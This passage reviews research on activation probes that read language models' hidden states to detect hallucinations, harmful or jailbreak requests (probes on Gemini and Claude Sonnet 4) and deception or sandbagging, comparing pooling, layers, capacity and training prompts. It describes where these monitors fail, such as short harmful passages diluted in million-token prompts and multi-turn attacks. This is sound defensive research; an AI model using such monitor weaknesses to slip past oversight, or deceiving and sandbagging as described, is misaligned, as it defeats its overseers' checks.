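The PRR is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57. A random ranking scores 0, a perfect ranking scores 1, and a ranking worse than chance scores below 0.

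PRR also works when answers are partly right. AUROC needs a cutoff between correct and incorrect answers, and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have set this cutoff fairly arbitrarily. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses a variant of PRR that counts only the first half of the curve, because few applications could reject more than half of their answers. Under this variant, the ranking above scores 0.25 instead of 0.57.

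### Five degrees of shift

Stacey and colleagues' framework, ProbeDrift, has five training conditions, ranging from the test dataset itself to a single dataset from another task. The team trained over 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, mostly to predict AlignScore, a score from 0 to 1 that a small language model assigns to an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Their main probe is SAPLMA, a four-layer MLP that takes as input hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens.

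They compared the probes with a score that needs no training, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer:

P(answer) = Πₜ P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens).

The table gives PRR on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets. Short answers have about two words and long ones about 38.

| Answers | Method | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
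|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | MLP probe, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short | MLP probe, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Short | Token probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long | MLP probe, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long | Token probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Stacey and colleagues tested eleven trained methods on short answers, using two models and four kinds of shift. Only one of the 88 results was better than the untrained token-probability score (0.59 against 0.57), and the method that produced it uses token probability as one of its inputs.

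Token probability is much less useful for long answers. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the probability of a two-token answer is 0.81 and that of a 40-token answer is about 0.015. Long answers can also be worded in many ways, so a low probability may reflect the choice of words rather than doubt about the facts. When Vashurin and colleagues grouped outputs by length, the PRR of token probability fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those of more than 210.

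The probes don't fill this gap, because they performed close to chance on long answers in every shifted condition, at least when correctness was measured with AlignScore.

Stacey and colleagues also built a hybrid that trusts the probe only near its training data. It ranks each new answer by its distance from the training examples, on a scale R from 0 to 1, and gives token probability a weight of

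min(1, R + 0.5).

The probe gets the rest of the weight, so it has no influence once R reaches 0.5. On short answers from Llama, the hybrid scored 0.66 on the training dataset and 0.61 in leave-one-out testing, better than either the probe or token probability alone. Under larger shifts it scored 0.57, the same as token probability.

### Changing one part of the probe

Stacey and colleagues compared designs by starting from the middle-layer MLP probe and changing one part at a time. The figures below are PRRs averaged over two models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and three datasets. The last column averages the results of leave-one-out testing and of training on a different task.

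| Part changed | Version | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Middle layer, average of answer tokens, four-layer MLP | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Features | Last layer | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Features | Attention to the previous token | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Readout | Last answer token | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Readout | Random answer token | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Readout | Average of prompt and answer tokens | 0.33 | 0.07 |
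| Capacity | Five-layer MLP | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Capacity | Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Capacity | Linear, closed form | 0.39 | 0.09 |

Moving the probe from the middle layer to the last lowers its score by 0.06 in-distribution and 0.21 out-of-distribution. The pattern held for most of the six models in a follow-up test. On average, probes on the middle layer scored 0.59 in-distribution and 0.20 after training on a different task, while probes on the last layer scored 0.55 and 0.05. The exception was Qwen-2.5-3B, where a probe eight layers above the middle did best in all three conditions.

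The middle layer isn't the best one for detecting every property, though. For prompt attacks, Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B was much more accurate at layer 27 than at layer 19, which is closer to the middle layer, 16. A developer probably has to choose the layer separately for each property, using data from outside the training sources.

Averaging over the answer's tokens helped only under the larger shift. Across the six models, averaging and reading the last token both scored 0.27 in leave-one-out testing. After training on a different task, averaging scored 0.20 and the last token 0.08. A random answer token did about as well as the last one out of distribution. Including the prompt in the average hurt performance, perhaps because the prompt's tokens come before the answer and can't carry information about it.

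Capacity made little difference by comparison. A linear probe fitted by gradient descent came within 0.02 of the four-layer MLP out-of-distribution, and a fifth layer didn't help. These differences are smaller than the variation between random seeds. Across five seeds on Llama, the MLP's score after training on a different task had a standard deviation of 0.05. Its mean was 0.22, compared with 0.30 in the single run that Stacey and colleagues had used.

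The fitting method for the linear probe mattered far more. A hidden state in Llama has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has more weights than training examples, of which there are 1,800. The closed-form solution, which finds the best-fitting weights in one calculation, can match every training score exactly, including the noise. Gradient descent approaches a solution in small steps, and stopping early limits how much noise it fits. Ridge regression, a closed-form method that penalises large weights, recovered only part of the lost performance, with an average of 0.14. Its penalty may have been too weak.

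*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports a similar pattern for logistic regression. Removing the penalty on large weights lowered mean AUROC from 0.952 to 0.928. Replacing the penalised linear probe with an MLP changed AUROC by at most 0.002 on any of nine model-dataset pairs. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also found that linear and MLP probes differed by at most 0.01 on twelve pairs. Both results are in-distribution, and in Lee and colleagues' tests the models read prepared true and false answers instead of writing their own.

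### Why accuracy falls on new datasets

The hidden states still contain information about correctness after a distribution shift. When Stacey and colleagues trained and tested linear probes on the same dataset, the probes could do well even where probes trained on other datasets failed. Probes therefore seem to fail on new datasets either because each dataset encodes the signal differently or because the probes give too little weight to the part of the signal that the datasets share.

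For each dataset, Lee and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of the true answers from that of the false ones. This difference is the main direction that a linear probe uses, and removing it reduced AUROC to 0.499. The directions from different datasets were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.12. A direction fitted to prepared answers also failed on answers that the model wrote itself, with an AUROC of 0.477.

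A single linear probe can still work on both datasets when their directions are at right angles, because it can add the two directions together. But it can learn the second direction only from data that contain it. This may be why leave-one-out training, which uses nine datasets, worked better on short answers than training on one. Adding more examples of the same kinds helped less reliably. When the middle-layer probe on Llama was trained on one task and tested on another, doubling the training data lowered its score from 0.30 to 0.17, while quadrupling the data gave a score of 0.32.

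### Nineteen kinds of feature

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of features on seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Each probe had about 800 training examples, and the default probe was linear.

One feature set, Internal Variance, reduces an answer to three numbers. The first measures how much the hidden states at different layers point in different directions. If h̄ₗ is the average hidden state of the answer at layer l, and the model has L layers plus the initial embeddings, it is

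1 − ‖ (1/(L+1)) Σₗ h̄ₗ / ‖h̄ₗ‖ ‖.

This is 0 if every layer points the same way. For two hidden states at right angles, it would be 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The second number, the covariance determinant, also measures spread across layers. The third is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

The table gives AUROCs for linear probes. The first column of results averages five language models, and the other two are for Qwen3-8B.

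| Features | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, average over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token at last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio, one number per attention head | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal Variance, three numbers | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
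| Covariance determinant alone | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |
| Entropy alone | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

Internal Variance performs much worse than the hidden states on the training dataset but much better on new formats. The lookback ratio, which measures how much attention goes to the prompt rather than to the answer so far, transfers almost perfectly between datasets with the same format but is close to chance on new formats. The yes-or-no questions in one of the datasets come with a passage, while trivia questions are a line long, so the normal balance of attention between prompt and answer probably differs between formats.

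Small size alone doesn't make features robust. The ten highest token probabilities also lost most of their accuracy, and the ranking of features changed considerably on Gemma-3-12B. A linear probe on a single-number feature can learn only whether a high value means "correct" or "incorrect", so if that relationship reverses on the new dataset, the probe's ranking of the answers reverses too. Entropy's AUROC of 0.421 would be 0.579 with the opposite sign. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. They therefore warn against treating the covariance determinant's higher score on new datasets as a sign of robustness.

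In a harder test, probes trained on all seven datasets checked individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The AUROCs below are averages over eight domains.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Internal Variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Probe on last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |

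Internal Variance again did better than the last hidden state, though only slightly on Gemma. But entropy, one of the three numbers Internal Variance uses, matched or beat it on all three models without any training. On these texts, the training and the other two numbers, both measures of spread, added nothing on average.

### When a larger classifier helps

Srey and colleagues also tried a small convolutional network (CNN) and an MLP with 32 hidden units in place of the linear probe. On the training dataset, both improved results for some weak features, such as Internal Variance, but added little for hidden states and attention features, which already worked well with a linear probe. On new datasets, the larger classifiers generally did worse than the linear probe.

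When the feature is a single number, a linear probe can only keep the feature's ranking or reverse it. An MLP's extra capacity lets it learn, for example, that middling values are the most reliable, but the useful range may be different in another dataset.

The comparison is clearest when both probes are trained on 128 labelled claims from biographies, with the last hidden state as the features. The MLP had a slightly higher AUROC on biographies from the same source, 0.737 compared with 0.724 for the linear probe. On the eight other sets of texts, the MLP did worse every time, with a mean of 0.572 compared with 0.608 for the linear probe. A linear probe trained on half as many labels also had a higher mean than the MLP, at 0.581.

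### How the labels change the result

A probe also depends on how the developer decides which training answers are correct. Stacey and colleagues trained the same MLP once on AlignScore and once on scores from GPT-5, which judged each answer against the reference. The table gives PRR on Llama. The long answers come from PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions.

| Answers | Training labels | Test labels | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
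|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Short | GPT-5 | AlignScore | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Short | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Long | AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Long | GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Long | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

On long answers, switching to GPT-5's scores for both training and testing raised PRR by 0.27 in each of the shifted conditions, more than any change of architecture they tested. The probe may not have become that much better at finding errors, because the definition of an error changed as well. In the fifth row, a probe trained on GPT-5's scores did no better than chance at predicting AlignScore on the same dataset, so the two labels must measure quite different things there. AlignScore gave low scores to answers that said only "yes" or "no", so a probe could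 learn to recognise those answers without learning much about whether they were right.

Srey and colleagues changed only the training labels and kept the test labels fixed, which makes the comparison cleaner. Training on labels from a language model gave the highest AUROC. They also had a person check 100 answers from each of three datasets. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the language model's labels matched the person's on 94% of answers, while AlignScore's matched on only 60%.

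AlignScore did much better in Stacey and colleagues' own check. On SciQ, its agreement with a human judge was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, slightly above GPT-5's 0.80. They compared pairs of answers to see which was better, while Srey and colleagues counted any answer with an AlignScore of at least 0.5 as correct. AlignScore may therefore rank short answers well but have the wrong cutoff, which would distort the results of a study that uses yes-or-no labels more than those of one that uses PRR.

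### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Stacey and colleagues describe linear probes as the one architecture that can be much less robust, while Srey and colleagues recommend them. Much of this conflict comes from how the probes were trained. Srey and colleagues trained theirs with a form of gradient descent and stopped when validation accuracy no longer improved. Their probes therefore correspond to the linear probe that did nearly as well as the MLP in ProbeDrift, not to the closed-form version that failed.

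A smaller difference between the studies is that, out-of-distribution, the MLP was ahead by 0.02 PRR in ProbeDrift but behind by 0.036 AUROC on the biography probes. The number of training examples is a likely reason, since an MLP can overfit more easily with 128 labels than with 1,800. The features also differed, because the biography probes read the last token at the last layer, where ProbeDrift found the weakest transfer. The choice of metric seems less likely to explain the reversal, as PRR and AUROC both depend on how the probe ranks the answers. Testing these explanations would require training both classifiers on the same hidden states with several amounts of data.

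The best feature also differed between the two studies, and neither study tested the other's. Srey and colleagues used hidden states from the last layer or from all layers together, never from the middle layer alone. Their poor result for the last layer on new formats agrees with ProbeDrift. Stacey and colleagues didn't test Internal Variance. The studies also define "different task" differently. In ProbeDrift, a probe might move from summaries to questions, while in Srey and colleagues' main comparison every answer was short and only the format changed.

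The studies disagree more about token probability. Srey and colleagues trained a probe on it that had an in-distribution AUROC of only 0.572, but they averaged the highest probability at each token, whereas Stacey and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. A multiple-choice answer such as "Answer: B" contains several tokens that the model is almost certain to write, so averaging can obscure its uncertainty about the letter. In ProbeDrift, perplexity, which also averages over tokens, scored 0.20 on SciQ with Llama, compared with 0.58 for the product. A trained probe can also learn the wrong sign from a small or unusual sample, while an untrained score always treats a more probable answer as more likely to be correct.

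## Misuse probes in deployment: where the pooling of tokens matters

Most answers in the hallucination studies were short, so an average over the tokens still reflected every part of the answer. But a prompt to Gemini can contain a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only twenty of them. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed the misuse probes Google now runs on Gemini, trained probes on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones. Some probes missed almost every attack in the long prompts, and changing the pooling alone was enough to catch nearly all of them.

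### How an average loses a short passage

The plainest probe averages the token scores w·xⱼ over the whole prompt. The attention probe replaces each xⱼ with yⱼ, the output of a small MLP, and adds up the weighted averages from several heads, each with its own qₕ and vₕ:

f(x) = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) (vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ].

MultiMax has no qₕ and keeps only the highest score for each head:

f(x) = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

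A third design, windowed attention, computes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one.

As an invented example, suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that score 8 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a pooled score above 0. Suppose also that a single-head attention probe gives each harmful token e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of a harmless one. These numbers give the following scores.

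| Length of prompt | Average | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 3.50 | 7.94 | 8 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.98 | 1.06 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.97 | 8 |

In a 10,000-token prompt with a short harmful passage, mean pooling gives almost the same average as for a harmless prompt, while attention pooling still flags the passage. In a million-token prompt, the harmless tokens outweigh the passage even with attention pooling.

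Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because longer prompts are more likely to cause false alarms. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. Windowed attention reduces this risk, because ten neighbouring tokens are less likely than a single token to score highly by chance.

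### Error rates on short, long and multi-turn inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, which included only 41 multi-turn attacks and no long prompts. The multi-turn attacks begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. They made the long test prompts by surrounding short requests with open-source code, up to about a million tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
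|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Trained with attention, run with MultiMax | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Windowed attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
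| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The two linear probes show the effect of pooling without any change in capacity, because the second is trained in exactly the same way as the first. When it runs, it computes a moving average at each token,

mⱼ = ½ w·xⱼ + ½ mⱼ₋₁,

and its score is the highest value of mⱼ in the prompt. This cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, and the share of jailbreaks missed from 70.5% to 3.0%. But false alarms on long ordinary prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%, and those on harmless multi-turn conversations about security rose from 8.2% to 75.4%. Running an attention-trained probe with MultiMax had a similar effect. It caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts.

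Some of these differences probably come from the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues set using short prompts. In the invented example, the million-token attack still gets a slightly higher attention score than a harmless prompt, so a lower threshold could separate the two if the scores had no noise. Windowed attention is more convincing evidence for better pooling because, with a threshold set on short prompts, it had low error rates on both long attacks and long ordinary prompts.

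Extra capacity helped much less. Doubling the heads from 10 to 20 left the windowed probe's weighted error almost unchanged, at 2.7%, but raised MultiMax's from 5.4% to 38.1%, mostly because of false alarms on long prompts. The cleanest test would compare a linear probe with an MLP, both averaging over all tokens, but the detailed results don't include the averaging MLP.

The attention probe's advantage over the averaging linear probe on short attacks could come from its MLP, its pooling or the training settings, which Kramár and colleagues had tuned for larger probes. When they used the same training code on public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.95. Undertraining can't explain the failure on long attacks, though, because the moving average fixed it without changing how the probe was trained.

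Training on long prompts was an alternative to better pooling. It cut the ordinary attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. It helped less with multi-turn attacks, of which the probe still missed 29.3%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data.

The weighted error combines nine test sets and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. According to the paper, these count 10 times as much as missed attacks, but the published totals match a ratio of 25. At 25, the linear probe that uses averaging has a lower weighted error than the one that uses a moving average (6.2% versus 8.6%). At 10, with the same thresholds, the moving average would have the lower error (8.5% versus 12.3%).

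### Random seeds and automated search

Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. The table shows the weighted test error for that seed, for the seed with the median validation error, and for the seed that did best on the test data.

| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
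|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Windowed attention | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| MultiMax | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |

Choosing a seed on validation data usually helped less than choosing a better design. In the last column, however, the best ordinary attention probe beat the best windowed one. Ordinary attention can therefore generalize well, but selecting on validation data did not find the seeds that would. When Kramár and colleagues resampled the seeds and repeated the selection, windowed attention won more than 99.6% of the time. A developer without long prompts for validation would therefore do better with windowed attention.

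A search for new designs also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. One of the good early ones was MultiMax with learned weights for combining the heads. The final design used both the highest and lowest values for each head, along with extra gates and penalties. The search therefore moved towards pooling by extreme values without anyone suggesting it.

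The final design had a weighted error of 2.5%, about the same as windowed attention, and neither was clearly better when the seeds were resampled. Some of the apparent progress during the search came from lucky seeds. AlphaEvolve used some long prompts to score candidate designs, so its result is weaker evidence of generalization from short prompts alone.

On the public datasets, where the training and test data had the same distribution, ordinary attention had a median AUROC of 0.983 and windowed attention 0.979, so an in-distribution test would have given no reason to choose the windowed probe.

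### Conversations where the whole text matters

Pooling made less difference in a study where the evidence was spread through the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's actions or answers could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six datasets from other sources, which included medical notes, conversations about using software tools, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

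They compared six kinds of pooling on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Five of them use the same number of learned weights: the average, the maximum, the last token, the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens, and a "softmax" average in which tokens with higher scores count more. With sⱼ = w·xⱼ, the softmax probe computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ sⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/5) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/5).

Differences among these five therefore come from readout, not capacity. The sixth, attention, learns a second set of weights that determine how much each token counts.

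The probes that pooled tokens with attention, softmax or a plain average did best, and they differed little. The last-token probe did consistently poorly. The maximum and the 40-token average came close to the best probes only on a set of doctor–patient dialogues. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, but softmax was slightly ahead on the test data, so attention's additional weights helped little.

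These results are compatible with those from Gemini. McKenzie and colleagues' texts had at most 4,000 tokens, and judging whether a conversation is high-stakes often requires reading all of it. A word such as "launder" may matter less once the rest of the conversation is clear. Their attention probe still showed some dilution. Its score could fall when a harmful request followed a harmless one, as in a prompt that asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

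A few labelled examples from the intended setting helped more clearly than attention did. McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probes on examples from the same sources as four of the test datasets, and 32 examples were enough to improve the average AUROC. With more examples, the probes overtook a prompted Llama-3.3-70B classifier, which had beaten every probe trained only on synthetic data. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 of the new examples. But training on these examples makes the test partly in-distribution, so the improvement doesn't show that the probes would do better on another unfamiliar source.

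The features mattered too. A support vector machine on weighted word counts did much worse on the test datasets than the attention probe. The choice of language model made less difference. The average AUROC was 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B.

### Adding capacity one step at a time

A study with fixed pooling gives a more direct test of capacity. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, averaged the hidden states over each prompt and then added polynomial terms to a linear probe. If z is the average hidden state, the full probe is

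f(z) = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The squared terms contain products of pairs of activations, so they can represent rules like XOR that a linear probe can't. Training adds one power at a time and leaves the earlier terms unchanged. On Gemma-3-27B, this increases the number of learned weights from 5,377 to about 1.4 million.

Oldfield and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives F1 as a percentage on held-out training data and on the dataset's test set. The MLP has about as many weights as the full polynomial.

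| Base model | Linear, held-out | Polynomial, held-out | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

On the test set, the polynomial terms added 0.04 to 1.35 points. Every probe scored about 9 to 13 points lower on the test set, even though both sets come from WildGuardMix, so the two must differ in some way. Extra capacity did not consistently reduce this drop. The polynomial probe's drop was smaller than the linear probe's by 0.3 points on Gemma and 0.6 on gpt-oss, but larger by 1.8 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. When Oldfield and colleagues extended the polynomial to the tenth power on Gemma, performance levelled off.

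The choice of layer could matter more than adding polynomial terms to the probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, moving the linear probe from layer 20 to layer 10 raised test F1 from 83.17 to 85.23. Adding the polynomial terms gained at most 0.84 points at any of the five layers tested from 10 to 24.

These results are all in-distribution or close to it. Oldfield and colleagues also tested the Gemma probes on three datasets they had not trained on, and the extra capacity did help there.

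| Test dataset | Measure | Linear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Harmful prompts caught | 78.7% | 82.8% | 82.2% |
| | False alarms | 12.5% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | Harmful texts caught | 85.4% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| | False alarms | 32.6% | 34.5% | 32.0% |
| HarmBench | Harmful prompts caught | 99.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

On ToxicChat and the OpenAI dataset, the polynomial caught more harmful text and raised fewer false alarms than the linear probe, so a looser threshold can't explain the improvement. Both used the same features, pooling and training data. This is evidence that more capacity can help on new data, although it comes from one layer of one model. Srey and colleagues found that an MLP did worse than a linear probe on new texts, but they trained it on only 128 claims, which may explain the different result.

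Different definitions of harm limit this kind of improvement. The polynomial and the MLP both flagged a request for "an interesting love story where the girl dies", which ToxicChat labels harmless. Oldfield and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to such differences in labelling.

### A linear probe and separate classifiers at Anthropic

A linear probe can compete with a much larger classifier when it has good features and a suitable readout. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4 at every layer and updates its score as the model writes its answer. They compared it with two separately fine-tuned classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on a model about a third of that size.

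The test set contained about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks from people whose attempts were not in the training data. With each of the three thresholds set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the smaller classifier and almost as few as against the Haiku one. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers.

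Much of the probe's performance depended on two changes to its training that add no weights. The first averages the token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that a single unusual token can't trigger an alarm. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In deployment, a moving average replaces the sliding window because it needs less memory.

The second change addresses a problem with the labels, which apply to a whole conversation even if its opening is harmless. Suppose two conversations start identically and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training error at token t by

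exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ),

where z̄ₜ is the smoothed score. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can give the opening a low score without much penalty, but a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation is costly. Either change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. These gains come from readout and the training objective, since the classifier was linear throughout.

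Cunningham and colleagues also found that performance fell as they removed layers from the probe's input. This result agrees with Sim and Park's results for harmful-prompt probes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of features, because each additional layer also adds weights to the probe.

The probe was most useful in combination with a fine-tuned classifier. Averaging its scores with those of the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two fine-tuned classifiers did. The probe's ranking of the jailbreak attempts also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two fine-tuned classifiers' rankings did with each other, so its errors were more independent. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which would normally overstate the benefit, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe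 and the Haiku classifier.

The probe makes different errors from the fine-tuned classifiers, which suggests that Sonnet's hidden states contain information the classifiers don't use. But the probe also differs from the classifiers in its base model, its pooling and whether training changes the features. To find out which difference matters, one could train the same kind of probe on Haiku 4.5's hidden states and check whether its errors are just as independent of the Haiku classifier's.

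## Deception probes: how prompts and training data shape what a probe can read

Deception is harder to label than a request for help with a cyberattack, which a person can usually recognize from the text alone. The same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another, so researchers often create training data for deception probes by instructing a model to lie. The wording of that instruction strongly affects the probe.

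### Training a probe on pairs of instructions

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, adapt a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They give the model a system prompt that tells it to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. After both prompts, they insert an identical statement as the model's answer, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They then train a logistic regression to predict from the hidden states which prompt the model received. It uses every token of the answer except the last five, so that it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

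The answer has the same words both times, but its hidden states also depend on the system prompt. As a simplification, suppose the hidden state for statement s after prompt p is the sum of two parts:

h(s, p) = c(s) + d(p).

The average difference between the two conditions is then d(deceptive) − d(honest). The statements cancel out, so the direction depends on the pair of prompts, not on the facts used for training.

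Natarajan and colleagues use these prompts only in training. In testing, the probe reads the model's own answers in unrelated scenarios. The choice of prompts therefore changes the hidden states the probe learns from, but not the ones it is tested on.

### How much each choice mattered

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompt pair, training facts, layer and tokens. They tested each probe on 150 answers from three deception datasets and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. A choice's share is the variation between the average scores of its options, as a fraction of the total variation. For example, if every probe trained with one prompt pair scored 0.8 and every probe trained with another scored 0.6, the choice of prompt pair would explain 100% of the variance.

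| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma-2-9B | Share of variance, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

These shares depend on the options tested. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 prompt pairs but tried only three layers on Gemma, all in the middle or later part of the model. Stacey and colleagues found a large difference between the middle and last layers for hallucination probes, so layer choice might have mattered more here with a wider range. Seven of the prompt pairs were controls for behaviours such as joking and role-play, which should make poor deception probes. If these controls were among those used for the 2,000 probes, they would have raised the prompts' share.

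Training data can still matter despite the low figure for training facts, because they include the prompts, which determine what the labels mean. Every probe was linear, so the analysis can't show whether prompts matter more than classifier capacity.

### Matching the probe to the kind of deception

Sixteen of the prompt pairs each target one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or outright lying. The table compares the standard honest-or-deceptive pair with whichever targeted pair did best on each dataset. The MASK datasets contain answers from models under pressure to lie. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.

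| Dataset | Standard prompts | Best targeted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| MASK, repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing the user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Using one probe for everything helped much less. The probe that did best on separate validation data raised mean AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721, while matched probes raised it by 0.108.

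The larger gain is an optimistic estimate because Natarajan and colleagues used the test data to choose the best prompts for each dataset. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe meant for a given kind beat the standard probe for 12 kinds and ranked in the top three for 8, so knowing the kind of deception in advance helps, but not reliably.

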